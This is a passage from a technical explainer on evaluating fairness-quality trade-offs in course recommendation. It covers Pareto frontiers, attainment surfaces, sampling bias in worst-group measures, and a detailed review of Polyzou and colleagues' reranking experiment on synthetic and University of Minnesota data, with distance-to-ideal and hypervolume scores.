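Neither method's own curve contains a dominated point. When the two curves are pooled, however, B's (5, 1) dominates A's (6, 2), and A's (3, 8) dominates B's (4, 9). The pooled frontier therefore contains points from both methods: (1, 20), (2, 12), (3, 8) and (5, 1), along with the point for the top-scored lists. An assignment that neither method found could still dominate any of these points except the one for the top-scored lists.

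A point is dominated if another point lies to its left and no higher, or directly below it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to US employment discrimination law, where a claimant may have to prove that the employer could have used a less discriminatory procedure that served its purpose equally well. The paper plots the fairness gap on the horizontal axis and prediction loss on the vertical axis, so such an alternative lies to the left of the contested model and no higher. Other papers reverse the direction of the axes. *FAROS* rescales fairness so that higher is better, which puts the best corner at the top right.

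### Lines and staircases

A straight line between A's points (1, 20) and (3, 8) passes through (2, 14), but the department may have no lists with those values. In the four-student example, the middle assignment lay well above such a line. Fonseca and Fleming (1996), in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, argue against interpolating because the frontier may not be smooth and, even if intermediate solutions exist, nobody knows what they are.

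Fonseca and Fleming instead draw the boundary of the region that the known solutions match or beat on both measures. They call it an attainment surface, and with two measures it is a staircase like the one in the plot. The staircase starts at the top-scored lists, runs right until it is directly above the next non-dominated point, drops to that point, and repeats. At a quality loss of 4%, the staircase is at 8% unfairness. A department willing to lose 4% can achieve that level of unfairness by choosing the point (3, 8), which loses only 3%.

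The staircase is the right drawing when every student gets a fixed list. If the department is willing to randomise, it can also use the straight line between two plans. Choosing between A's two plans with equal probability gives an expected quality loss of at most 2% and an expected unfairness of at most 14%. The axis labels should then read "expected quality loss" and "expected unfairness".

Polyzou and colleagues join solutions with consecutive weights by lines. The lines show the order of the sweep, which helps readers spot a curve that doubles back, but positions on the lines between the points have no meaning. Thin dotted lines would make this clearer.

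### Comparing methods at the same loss or the same unfairness

Each method also has its own staircase. Reading both at the same quality loss gives:

| Quality loss allowed | Lowest unfairness with A | Lowest unfairness with B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 32% | A |
| 2% | 20% | 12% | B |
| 3% | 8% | 12% | A |
| 4% | 8% | 9% | A |
| 5% | 8% | 1% | B |
| 6% | 2% | 1% | B |

The better method depends on how much quality the department will give up. One can also compare the quality lost at the same level of unfairness. At 10% unfairness, A loses 3% of quality and B loses 4%. At 2% unfairness, A loses 6% and B loses 5%. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* that people who build classifiers often handle precision and recall this way, holding one at a required level and improving the other.

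Comparing the methods at the same weight would be misleading. A's solution dominates B's at α = 0.3, but B's dominates A's at α = 0.5, so someone promoting either method could pick a weight at which it does better on both measures. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends plotting each method's whole sweep partly to rule out this kind of selection.

Two methods with identical curves can seem to differ at a given weight if their solvers respond to it differently and one moves further along the curve. If one method rescales its measures or penalises a different kind of unfairness, the same weight also sets a different trade-off between fairness and quality. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) therefore judges its models by the fairness and accuracy they achieve. On an insurance dataset, every setting tested was non-dominated. On one version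 of a survival-prediction task, the frontier was much sparser, so a higher weight did not reliably increase fairness.

A single average over the range can hide these differences. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) measures how much fairer one class of policies is than another at each level of utility for the decision-maker, then adds up the differences. For quality losses from 1% to 6%, A's staircase averages only 0.4 percentage points less unfairness than B's, but A is ahead by 12 points at some losses and B is ahead by 8 at others.

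The methods being compared also need the same underlying model. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained about 11,000 classifiers to test whether elaborate fairness methods improve on postprocessing, which leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because they compared postprocessing with perfectly equal error rates to methods that allowed some inequality, and because the competing methods used different underlying models. A method could then seem better at fairness only because its underlying model was more accurate.

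Cruz and Hardt measured how good each fairness-trained classifier's underlying scores were by choosing new thresholds for accuracy alone, which they call "unprocessing". They then postprocessed the single model with the highest unprocessed accuracy to many levels of unfairness. On each of five census datasets, the resulting curve matched or dominated all 1,000 models trained on that dataset.

For FaiREO's plot, a common starting point means the same table of scores, the same groups and fair shares, and the same k.

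### Exchange rates and knees

The exchange rate between neighbouring points is the unfairness removed divided by the quality lost, both in percentage points. On the pooled frontier:

| Step | Unfairness removed | Quality lost | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 32) to (1, 20) | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| (1, 20) to (2, 12) | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| (2, 12) to (3, 8) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| (3, 8) to (5, 1) | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |

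A department that wants unfairness to fall by at least five points for each point of quality lost should stop at (2, 12). It can read this choice from the table without translating its preference into a weight.

A knee is a point where the exchange rate drops sharply, so that beyond it the same gain in fairness requires a much larger loss of quality. The clearest knee here is (2, 12), where the rate halves from 8 to 4. Finding knees from the numbers is safer than finding them by eye, because stretching one axis can make a corner look sharper or blunter but doesn't change the ratio between two successive rates.

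A knee also depends on which points the sweep found. With A's points alone, the rates are 12, 6 and 2, and the sharpest drop comes at (3, 8). Adding B's points moves it to (2, 12). A knee isn't automatically the right choice, either. A department legally required to keep unfairness below 5% has to go past it. If a department has promised to lose no more than 1% of quality, it has to stop before the knee.

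### Shapes that signal trouble

If each run minimises αO + (1 − α)Q exactly, raising α never raises unfairness or lowers quality loss, as proved earlier. As α rises, the plotted point should therefore move down and to the right or stay where it is. On some real curves, including several of FaiREO's, unfairness instead stays the same or rises while quality loss keeps growing.

Suppose that B also runs at α = 0.7 and returns (7, 1). Its weighted sum is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 7 = 2.8. The solution B found at α = 0.5, (5, 1), has a weighted sum of only 2.2 at the new weight, so the new run missed a better solution. Checking for this takes almost no computation. At each weight, the run's own solution should have the lowest weighted sum of all the solutions found so far.

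If every run passes this test on the measures that the solver used, a bend must have another cause. Often the plot shows different measures or data from the solver's. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) compares ways of making a classifier's predictions independent of group among people with the same true outcome. It plots the models first by measures from information theory, then by accuracy and the gap in error rates, which matter more in deployment. On data about bank customers, one method backtracked even on the first plot, and another lost much of its utility along part of the path. Several became unstable or non-monotone on the second plot.

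Exchange rates can reveal failures that are hard to see on the plot. In an exact sweep, the rates never increase as the weight rises, because minimizing a weighted sum never selects a point above the line joining two others. B's rates are 10, then 1.5, then 8. The rise from 1.5 to 8 shows that (4, 9) lies above the line from (2, 12) to (5, 1), so an exact sweep would not return it at any weight. At α = 0.3, its weighted sum is 5.5, compared with 3.8 for (5, 1).

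A's run at 0.3 also fails the test, since its solution, (3, 8), has a weighted sum of 4.5. But (3, 8) is on the pooled frontier, and it is the best known solution for weights between 0.20 and 0.22. This is another reason to keep every solution, including those from runs that fail at their own weight.

A cluster of points usually means the weights were badly spaced, as in the four-student example. Without weight labels, a plot of that sweep would look like a single run of the method. The remedy is to add weights between those that gave different results, using the tie formula from earlier.

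A gap in the plot has three possible explanations. The sweep may have skipped the weights that lead there, the gap may contain unsupported points, or it may contain no useful trade-offs. The points (3, 8) and (5, 1) tie at a fairness weight of 2/9, or about 0.22. If an exact run at that weight finds nothing below the line joining them, the next step is to minimise unfairness with quality loss capped just under 5%. A result below 8% would be an unsupported point. If an exact solver returns 8% again, no point in the gap improves on (3, 8).

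### Seeds and samples

An algorithm that breaks ties at random or starts from a random position can produce points that differ between runs on both axes. Polyzou and colleagues generated five versions of each synthetic dataset from different random seeds, averaged the results and reported separate standard errors for unfairness and quality loss. Their full search, GHC(NoNe), was very consistent in unfairness but less so in quality loss, and GHC-Inc was the reverse. Error bars on only one axis would have made one of these algorithms look more consistent than it was.

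Averaging the points can itself mislead. Suppose that, at the same weight, one seed gives (2, 12) and another gives (5, 1). Their average is (3.5, 6.5), which neither run produced. This average lies below the pooled staircase, which is at 8% there, so it looks better than any result the methods produced.

Fonseca and Fleming avoid this by asking how often runs reach a given target. For a target quality loss q and unfairness u:

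```
attainment(q, u) = share of runs with at least one solution where Q ≤ q and O ≤ u
```

If seven runs out of ten find a solution with at most 3% quality loss and at most 10% unfairness, the attainment of (3, 10) is 70%. The 50% attainment surface is the boundary of the region that at least half of the runs reach. It serves as a median, and the 25% and 75% surfaces form a band around it. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) provides software that draws these surfaces and bands for two objectives.

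Attainment surfaces also let readers compare algorithms region by region. Fonseca and Fleming ran two genetic algorithms 21 times each on an engineering problem. At 95% confidence, the second was better towards the ends of the frontier and worse in the middle, but the difference in the middle was not significant at 99%. They caution that each attainment figure applies to a single target, so a 50% surface does not mean that half of the runs reach all of it.

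The sample of people is another source of variation. If a department has already chosen lists for all of its current students, Q and O describe those lists exactly, given the scores. They become estimates when the department uses them to predict results for next year's students, or when researchers measure quality from a sample of users' choices.

#### The largest of several noisy numbers

Taking the maximum over groups makes sampling error worse, because it tends to select a group whose measured loss is too high by chance. Suppose every group has a true quality loss of 4%, measured with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The largest measured loss will then average 4.8% with three groups, 5.5% with ten and 6.5% with 100.

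*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets for testing fairness, gives a formula for this effect. The formula puts the worst result among G similar groups about σ√(2 ln G) beyond the mean, where σ is the standard deviation of their results. For normally distributed errors, this is an upper limit on the average gap. With 100 groups, it gives 3.0σ, while the true average is 2.5σ. The formula still shows that the bias grows slowly with the number of groups and in proportion to the noise, which is greatest in small groups.

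The same paper tests a steadier measure, the average of the three worst groups. With 64 groups, choosing models by this average instead of the single worst group improved worst-group test accuracy in five of six image collections. For birds, it rose from 84% to 94%.

FaiREO's unfairness measure is particularly sensitive to chance because it adds up absolute gaps, which cannot cancel out. If each of the 188 Minnesota students received five of the 59 courses at random, unfairness would be about 11% for the largest group but roughly 74% for the 11 or so transfer students, so the maximum would almost always be theirs. The lists really would be uneven, but that would not be evidence of bias in the recommender. Reshuffling the students among the groups many times and recalculating O each time gives a baseline for the unfairness that chance alone produces.

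The bootstrap, a standard way of measuring uncertainty, does not remove the bias. It repeatedly samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the result for each sample. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 100 groups of 50 people whom a model served equally well. In 1,000 repetitions, the nominal 95% intervals for the variance between groups never included the true value of zero. Resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy, and both sources of noise inflate the apparent differences. Lum and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts both. The corrected intervals included the true value at least 93% of the time in all four of their scenarios. The correction works for the variance, but they offer no equivalent for the maximum.

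Hsu and colleagues' rule of thumb for how finely to read such results is that a fairness tolerance should be larger than the sampling error. That error shrinks with the square root of the group size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

### Choosing a weight before looking at the test results

The weight that looks best on a set of data would probably do a little worse on new data. The usual safeguard is to choose the weight on one part of the data, the validation set, and report its results on another, the test set. A department could choose its weight with the autumn students and test it on the spring students. If A's weight of 0.3 gave (3, 8) in autumn and gives (4, 11) in spring, the spring figures are the ones to publish, even if another weight would have done better in spring.

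Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) show in *Mind the Gap* that solutions on the validation frontier can change order or become dominated on the test data. Dropping the newly dominated ones from the test plot would hide solutions that a user relying on the validation results might have chosen. Feurer and colleagues therefore draw two fronts from the solutions selected on the validation data. The optimistic front contains those that no other selected solution dominates on the test data, and the pessimistic front contains the worst of the selected solutions.

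They tried this on a model that predicts credit risk, scoring each front by the area it dominates. When they tried 500 settings instead of 200, the validation score rose from 0.643 to 0.656, but the pessimistic test score fell from 0.606 to 0.572. The longer search found more settings that looked good only on the validation data.

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) combines several of these precautions. For each random seed, it selects the non-dominated classifiers on validation data and orders them by validation unfairness. It then measures test accuracy and test unfairness at five evenly spaced levels of validation unfairness and averages the results over the seeds. The procedure interpolates between classifiers, so a user can attain the plotted values only by choosing between two classifiers at random. Cruz and Hardt also select on validation data and draw a 95% bootstrap band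 around the test frontier.

Even a correctly chosen weight may not deliver the intended balance between groups. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse a linear model for two groups, fitted to limited data. The fitted model misses its intended point on the frontier, and can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. The largest miss anywhere along the frontier shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the groups' sample sizes. The best way to divide any further data collection depends on the groups. If they differ greatly and little is known about their characteristics beforehand, Fallah and colleagues recommend sampling them in similar numbers, even when the planner cares more about one of them.

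## The course recommendation experiment

In 2021, Polyzou and colleagues tested how far reranking could even out course recommendations between groups and how much quality would be lost. They ran their four search algorithms on 30 synthetic datasets and on three semesters of scores for real students at the University of Minnesota. Every list had five courses, each group's fair share of a course was its share of the student body, and the fairness weight ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

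### Synthetic students

Each synthetic dataset has 60 courses and 600 students, who are split into two or four groups. The generator sorts the courses into four buckets and gives each group an average score for each bucket. It draws the first group's four averages from a normal distribution with mean 1, then gives the other groups the same four numbers in a different order. Individual students' scores vary around their group's averages with a standard deviation of 0.3.

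In an invented example, group A might average 1.4, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6 on the four buckets, and group B 0.9, 1.4, 0.6 and 1.1. Most of group A's recommendations would then come from the first bucket and most of group B's from the second. The groups' top-scored lists would still be about equally good, because both groups have the same four averages in a different order.

The spread of the averages sets the difficulty. In the hard datasets they have a standard deviation of 0.3, and in the medium ones 0.1. The easy datasets have no favoured buckets at all, since every score is a random number between 0 and 1. The results are averages over the five versions of each combination of difficulty and number of groups:

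| Groups | Difficulty | Unfairness of top-scored lists | Quality loss when unfairness reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Easy | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | Medium | 22.0% | 2% |
| 2 | Hard | 44.1% | 10% |
| 4 | Easy | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 4 | Medium | 25.1% | 2.5% |
| 4 | Hard | 45.0% | 10.0% |

In every row, the search removed all the unfairness with at least one combination of algorithm and weight, but not with all of them. In the easy datasets, this reduced quality only slightly. When a student has 60 random scores between 0 and 1, the fifth-highest averages 0.92 and the sixth-highest 0.90, so replacing one with the other lowers the quality of that student's list by about 0.3%. In the hard datasets, a fair list often has to include courses from a bucket that the student's group scores much lower.

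The unfairness in the easy datasets comes from chance alone, because the generator treats every group alike. The published figures can therefore be checked against the formula for o_p. If two groups of 300 students each receive five of 60 courses at random, the formula gives an average unfairness of about 10.8%. For the worst of four groups of 150, it gives about 20%. The published figures, 5.2% and 10.0%, are almost exactly half of these. The most likely explanation is that the experiment counted each misplaced recommendation once, whereas the formula counts it twice. Polyzou and colleagues do not mention a difference. If the counting did differ, the published percentages fit their description of unfairness as a share of recommendations better than the formula does, but anyone repeating the experiment from the formula would get values about twice as high.

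### Minnesota students

The real data come from ten years of undergraduate transcripts in computer science and engineering, ending in autumn 2015. Polyzou and colleagues kept only full-time students who went on to graduate. They built a recommender from the earlier semesters, used it to score courses for the students in the last three, and treated each of those semesters as a separate dataset:

| Semester | Students | Courses | Unfairness of top-scored lists |
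|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2014 | 188 | 59 | 16.5% |
| Spring 2015 | 170 | 54 | 14.9% |
| Autumn 2015 | 112 | 55 | 22.1% |

The transcripts did not record gender, race or income, so Polyzou and colleagues used students' route into the university as a stand-in for socioeconomic status. They divided students into three groups: those who entered from high school with fewer than 15 transferred credits (19% of students in autumn 2014), those who entered from high school with more than 15 (76%), and those who transferred from other colleges (6%).

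In all three semesters, reranking cut unfairness to 2% or lower with a quality loss of less than 10%. For autumn 2014, the paper gives more detail on GHC-Tabu, the variant that can make worsening moves to escape a local minimum:

| Fairness weight | Unfairness to the most affected group | Standard deviation across groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 5.87% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 0.43% |

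The smallest weight achieved almost half of the reduction that the largest one did. An earlier version of the experiment suggests that a small weight can reduce unfairness with little loss of quality. In *Models and Algorithms for Performance Prediction and Course Recommendation in Higher Education*, Polyzou (2020) combined the groups' values using both the maximum and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). On the spring 2015 data, a weight of 0.2 cut the L2 norm of unfairness from 17.2% to 9.4%. The L2 norm of quality loss stayed below 0.75%, so no group lost more than that.

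#### Why unfairness stopped short of zero

Polyzou and colleagues say the real data is difficult because each student has only a few high-scoring courses, so good replacements are scarce. Group sizes are another obstacle. The published percentages for autumn 2014 fit only one division of the 188 students, into groups of 35, 142 and 11. For unfairness to be exactly zero, the 11 transfer students must receive 11/188 of every course's recommendations. Since 11 and 188 have no common factor, this is a whole number only if all 188 students see the course. The only perfectly fair solution is therefore to show everyone the same five courses. The same is true of the other two semesters. In the synthetic data with two equal groups, a course only needs an even number of recommendations.

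Even 1.3% is demanding, because it allows at most 12 of the department's 940 recommendations to be for courses that no transfer student sees. If one transfer student sees a course, about 17 students in total should see it. A specialised course that suits five students would usually have to be dropped from the lists or recommended to about a dozen more students. Some of the quality loss near zero unfairness may therefore come from adjusting the lists to fit whole numbers of students in a very small group, which does little to correct a pattern of unequal treatment.

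### How the four searches compared

#### The full search got stuck with four groups

On the easy data with four groups, the full search, GHC(NoNe), never brought unfairness below 2%, even at a fairness weight of 0.9, while GHC-Tabu reduced it to zero. As the four-group data got easier, the full search did worse relative to GHC-Tabu and changed fewer recommendations before stopping.

Taking the maximum unfairness over groups helps explain this. Suppose four groups of 150 students are tied for the highest unfairness, and the search replaces one group A student's recommendation of a course the group sees too often with a course it sees too rarely. Group A's gap shrinks by 0.75 recommendations in each course. The swap also changes how many students see each course, which shifts the other groups' fair shares by 0.25. Group B's gaps shrink in both courses only if it saw the first too rarely and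 the second too often. The maximum falls only if unfairness falls for all four groups. Otherwise, a swap that adds to the quality loss raises V. The search can then run out of useful swaps while much unfairness remains.

Two groups of equal size cannot block each other in this way, because their unfairness is always the same. With two groups, the full search did reach zero.

Results from the thesis support this explanation. When Polyzou used the L2 norm, which counts an improvement in any group, the full search did best with both two and four groups. The easy data probably caused the most trouble because chance spreads unfairness fairly evenly across the four groups, leaving them nearly tied from the start.

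GHC(Gc), the limited search, can run into the same ties. Polyzou suggests it gets further because its choice of group and course gives it a direction that the full search lacks. It was also about ten times as fast. Choosing the group by its contribution to V as a whole, instead of by its unfairness, brought no improvement.

On the medium data with two groups, GHC-Tabu and the full search, GHC(NoNe), ended at about the same point, but at smaller weights unfairness was 7% for GHC-Tabu and 13% for GHC(NoNe). GHC-Tabu might also have lost more quality at those weights, so its lower unfairness does not make it the better method.

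#### The limited search lost quality for nothing

On one hard dataset with two equal groups, GHC-Tabu reached zero unfairness at a weight of 0.4, with less quality loss than the other methods. At weights above 0.5, unfairness was still zero, but the quality loss was larger and split unevenly between the two groups. GHC(Gc) did the same. Polyzou and colleagues say that a high weight leads the search to make poor choices early on that it cannot undo later.

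Each run starts from the top-scored lists and tries removing one course from one group. At a low weight, a swap that greatly lowers the score of a student's list raises V, so the search rejects it and tries another course or the other group. At 0.9, quality counts for so little that almost any swap that reduces unfairness lowers V. The search accepts such a swap without checking whether changing another course or group would reduce unfairness as much with less loss of quality.

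Ties may explain why one group lost more. If two equal groups are always tied, the code has to choose one. If it always picks the first, a high fairness weight could lead it to make nearly all the changes in that group's lists. At a lower weight, it would reject swaps there that reduce quality too much and move on to the second group, which would spread the loss.

Once unfairness is zero, the search cannot easily recover lost quality. Suppose that courses in the lists of a group of 300 score 1.5 on average. Giving one student back a course that scores 0.3 more would reduce the group's quality loss by about 0.013 percentage points. It would also raise unfairness by at least 0.033 points, because it upsets the balance in two courses. At a weight of 0.9, the unfairness term would rise by more than 20 times as much as the quality term would fall. Recovering quality while keeping the balance takes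 at least two swaps, such as giving the course back to one student and taking it from another in the same group. The first swap raises V. GHC(Gc) never makes a swap that raises V, but GHC-Tabu can, which is why it sometimes reduced the loss of the worst-off group.

The solution at 0.4 dominates all these extra points because it also has zero unfairness but a smaller quality loss, so anyone using the method can keep the earlier lists.

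The full search avoided this problem on the same dataset because it compares swaps across all groups and courses before each move. GHC-Inc avoided it by stopping once unfairness reached zero.

#### Choosing between the variants

GHC-Inc's safeguard works only if unfairness reaches exactly zero. If unfairness gets close to zero but doesn't reach it, the algorithm keeps making swaps that improve fairness slightly and lose some quality each time. In the autumn 2014 data, where only identical lists for everyone would have been perfectly fair, Polyzou and colleagues found GHC-Inc's quality losses "surprisingly high". On datasets where both methods reached zero unfairness, GHC-Tabu reached it at the same weight with less quality loss.

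GHC-Tabu was otherwise only slightly better than GHC(Gc), so the paper's scatter plots leave GHC(Gc) out. On the synthetic datasets, GHC-Tabu's values of V also varied least across random seeds. Polyzou and colleagues recommend GHC-Inc for a department that wants to improve fairness somewhat without losing much quality, and GHC-Tabu for one that wants to remove as much unfairness as possible.

This ranking is less settled than the recommendation suggests. Polyzou's thesis, a year earlier, described GHC-Inc as one of the worst performers and left it out of the plots of real data because it did so poorly there. In the thesis, the best method was the full or limited search, with or without the tabu list, depending on the dataset and the norm. The thesis and the paper share most of their design, including the number of students, the weights and the three semesters. A department with its own data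 would do well to run several variants and pool their solutions.

### What the scores and groups stand for

Polyzou and colleagues did not compute the true frontier or a lower bound on the loss. Their searches reached zero unfairness on the hard data with a 10% loss, but some other set of lists might reach it with a smaller one. The rest of the design limits what we can conclude about students from any of these percentages.

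The Minnesota scores come from Scholars Walk, a recommender that Polyzou developed with two colleagues. It links each course to the courses past students took the following semester, weighted by how often they took them. For each student, it starts from last semester's courses, follows these links at random, and scores every course by the probability of ending up there, with a penalty for popular courses. Polyzou tested it on 23 majors by recommending each student as many courses as they went on to take. The recommendations included 46.6% of the courses students took, compared with 33.6% for recommendations of the most popular courses in the major.

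A high score therefore means that students with similar recent courses tended to take this one next. "Quality loss" on the real data partly measures how far the new lists depart from past enrolment, which is where Polyzou and colleagues locate the bias they want to correct. A low score may therefore result from observation bias. But past enrolment also reflects prerequisites and degree requirements, so a low score may instead mean that the student isn't ready for the course, and the scores don't distinguish between these two cases.

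The group labels are rough proxies. Polyzou and colleagues cite reports that minority and low-income students are underrepresented in Advanced Placement classes, which let high school students earn university credit, and that almost half of transfer students come from two-year colleges. The researchers do not know which colleges the Minnesota students came from. The first group must include some well-off students and the second some poor ones, so balancing recommendations across the three groups could still give rich and poor students quite different lists.

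Transferred credits may also affect what a student needs, since someone who arrives with a semester's worth has probably covered some introductory material already. The recommender gives zero to courses a student has taken, so some of the initial 14.9% to 22.1% unfairness could reflect students being at different stages of the degree. The default target still requires each group to see introductory and advanced courses in proportion to its size.

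The students in the test had already chosen their courses and never saw the reranked lists, so the experiment could not show whether a recommendation leads anyone to consider a course, enrol in it or do well. Polyzou and colleagues also argue that fairer lists would weaken the feedback loop in which biased recommendations produce biased enrolment data. They ran only one round, but testing this claim would require several rounds of recommendation and retraining.

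The experiment is sometimes cited for more than it found. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (2023), a review, states that Polyzou "found" a course recommender giving a student biased results, and mentions women who rarely see intensive programming courses. In the thesis, that example is a hypothetical story about Anna. The Minnesota data did not include gender, so the experiment could not show whether the real recommender treated women differently.

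### Later work

No replication or direct extension of the experiment appears to have been published by late 2026. Researchers have since tested language models for bias in educational advice. *From Interests to Insights* compares pairs of queries that differ only in the student's stated sex, race or sexuality, and checks how often each of the ten most recommended courses appears. This design handles one of FaiREO's difficulties better, because differences in academic stage cannot account for the result.

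*Where Should I Study?* also measures how well the recommended degree programmes match users' stated interests. The two language models, Llama and Gemma, matched men's interests better than women's. Gemma did worst for transgender users, who were more likely to receive suggestions such as social work when they had asked for computer science. In FaiREO's terms, this would be a difference in the quality of the starting lists, so measuring quality loss relative to those lists would not capture it. Neither of these studies reranks the recommendations to trace a trade-off, so we can't use them to check FaiREO's figures for quality loss.

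## How far a method is from the ideal point and from the frontier

Polyzou and colleagues describe (0,0) on their plots as the ideal model, which invites readers to judge a method by its distance from that point. On their hard synthetic data, the lists with no unfairness lost 10% of quality, so they lie ten percentage points from the ideal. Nobody knows whether any lists could remove all the unfairness there with a smaller loss. On the easy data with four groups, the full search never got below 2% unfairness and may have ended only slightly more than two points from the ideal. Yet it demonstrably fell short of what was possible, because another search removed all the unfairness on the same data with a quality loss of 0.5%.

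A method's distance from (0,0) therefore depends partly on the method and partly on how near the frontier itself comes to the ideal.

### When the ideal point can be reached

The point (0,0) is reachable only if the top-scored lists are already fair or some courses tie. In the four-student example, if A1 scored both X and Y at 0.90, moving A1 to Y would lose no quality and would reduce unfairness from 100% to 50%. If B1 also scored both courses at 0.90, the department could reach (0,0) by moving both students, even though a recommender that broke the ties the other way would start at 100% unfairness.

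Minimizing unfairness while allowing each student only the lists that tie for the highest quality tests whether the ideal point is reachable. Scores computed to many decimals rarely tie exactly, but recommenders are rarely accurate to that many decimals. A department may treat scores of 0.901 and 0.900 as interchangeable, yet swapping those two courses still counts as a tiny quality loss. A point just to the right of the ideal can therefore be as good as the ideal in practice.

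Zero unfairness can also be impossible because recommendations are counted in whole numbers. Suppose that group A has three students and group B has two, and each student sees one course, either X or Y. If recommendations are to match each group's share of the population, group A should receive three fifths of each course's recommendations. A course recommended to only one, two, three or four students cannot meet that share exactly, so the lists are perfectly fair only if all five students see the same course. Now suppose that one member of group A has already taken X, another has taken Y, and the department never recommends a course to a student who has taken it. Both courses must then be recommended, so unfairness cannot be zero.

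The best the department can do is show X to one student from each group and Y to the other three. Group B should then get 0.8 of X's recommendations and 1.2 of Y's, but it gets one of each. The two gaps add up to 0.4, or 20% of the two recommendations group B receives, and no algorithm can get below that.

The Minnesota department has a milder version of this problem. Because 11 of its 188 students are transfers, they can have an exactly fair share of a course only if everyone sees it or nobody does. If students have taken different courses, there may not be five courses open to everyone. Small departures from a fair share also add up. If a course is shown to ten students, the fair share is 0.59 transfer students. Showing it to one, the closest whole number, adds 0.75 percentage points to that group's unfairness.

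Rampisela and colleagues call a measure's inability to reach its theoretical best score on a given dataset "non-realisability". They use fairness measures that can be corrected for it. One could correct O by subtracting the lowest unfairness any assignment can achieve. In the five-student example, this would move the target from (0,0) to (0,20%). That target would usually be unattainable too, because the lists with the least unfairness tend to lose some quality.

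A method can be far from the ideal point (0,0) and still be optimal. In the original four-student example, no method can get closer to that point than assignment F, which is 8.3 percentage points away.

### Distance to the ideal as a score

Within a single dataset, the frontier is the same for every method, so it might seem safe to rank methods by their distance to (0,0). The usual formula is the straight-line distance, with a factor c that sets how heavily quality loss counts relative to unfairness:

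```
distance = √( (c × Q)² + O² )
```

These are the distances for the solutions that methods A and B found on the trade-off plot:

| Solution | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored lists (0, 32) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| A (1, 20) | 20.0 | 20.2 | **22.4** |
| B (2, 12) | 12.2 | 13.4 | 23.3 |
| A (3, 8) | 8.5 | **12.0** | 31.0 |
| B (4, 9) | 9.8 | 15.0 | 41.0 |
| B (5, 1) | **5.1** | 15.0 | 50.0 |
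| A (6, 2) | 6.3 | 18.1 | 60.0 |

In raw percentages, B's (5, 1) is nearest to the ideal point. If each point of quality loss counts ten times as much as a point of unfairness, A's (1, 20) is nearest. Every non-dominated solution is nearest for some value of this weight, c. The nearest is (5, 1) up to about c = 2, then (3, 8) up to 4, (2, 12) up to 9.2 and (1, 20) up to 25. Beyond that, the unchanged lists are nearest. Someone who reports that a method is "closest to the ideal" has therefore decided how much quality a reduction in unfairness is worth, perhaps without noticing.

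Using raw percentages amounts to choosing c = 1, which is arbitrary because a percentage point of unfairness and a percentage point of lost score have only the unit in common. Dividing each measure by its largest value on the plot is arbitrary too, because adding a useless method can change which of the other two looks better. Here, the largest values are 6% for quality loss and 32% for unfairness, so c is 32/6, or 5.3, and (2, 12) wins. Suppose somebody adds a third method whose only solution is (12, 3). It is worse than (5, 1) on both measures, so nobody should use it, but it raises the largest quality loss to 12%. This lowers c to 2.7, and (3, 8) wins instead.

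Because both measures are at least zero and lower is better, a dominated solution is always further from (0,0) than the solution that dominates it, for any positive c. Distance to the ideal can also select some solutions that no weighted sum would choose, because the set of points within a given distance of the origin has a curved edge that can reach a little way into a dent in the frontier. In the four-student example, the unsupported point M is the closest of all when c is between about 8 and 16.

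A fair way to use the score is to fix c before running anything, for reasons the department can defend, and then report how the ranking changes for other values of c. Each column of the table above takes one line of code.

### Scoring a whole curve by its area

The hypervolume scores the whole curve of solutions that a method produces, while distance to the ideal point scores one solution at a time. With two measures, the hypervolume is the area that the method's solutions dominate, cut off at a reference point that is worse than all or most of them. In the plot, this area lies above the staircase, below the reference unfairness, and to the left of the reference quality loss. A larger area is better. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) credits the idea to Zitzler and Thiele and calls the hypervolume the only common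 score that is strictly Pareto-compliant, meaning that when one set of solutions dominates another, the dominating set always has the higher value.

Changing the units of an axis does not affect the ranking, provided that the reference point changes with them. If quality loss counts ten times as much, both methods' areas become ten times as large. This is an advantage over distance to the ideal, but the reference point brings back much of the same difficulty. With the reference unfairness at 35%, methods A and B score as follows:

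| Reference quality loss | Area for A | Area for B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 100.5 | 95 | A |
| 7% | 147 | 146 | A |
| 8% | 180 | 180 | tie |
| 10% | 246 | 248 | B |
| 50% | 1,566 | 1,608 | B |

The first row follows a common rule that sets the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value of each measure among the non-dominated solutions. Here, the pooled frontier ends at a quality loss of 5%, so the reference for quality loss is 5.5%. A's solution at (6, 2) is therefore outside the region and contributes zero. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that the values can be highly sensitive to the reference point and that a solution beyond it contributes zero.

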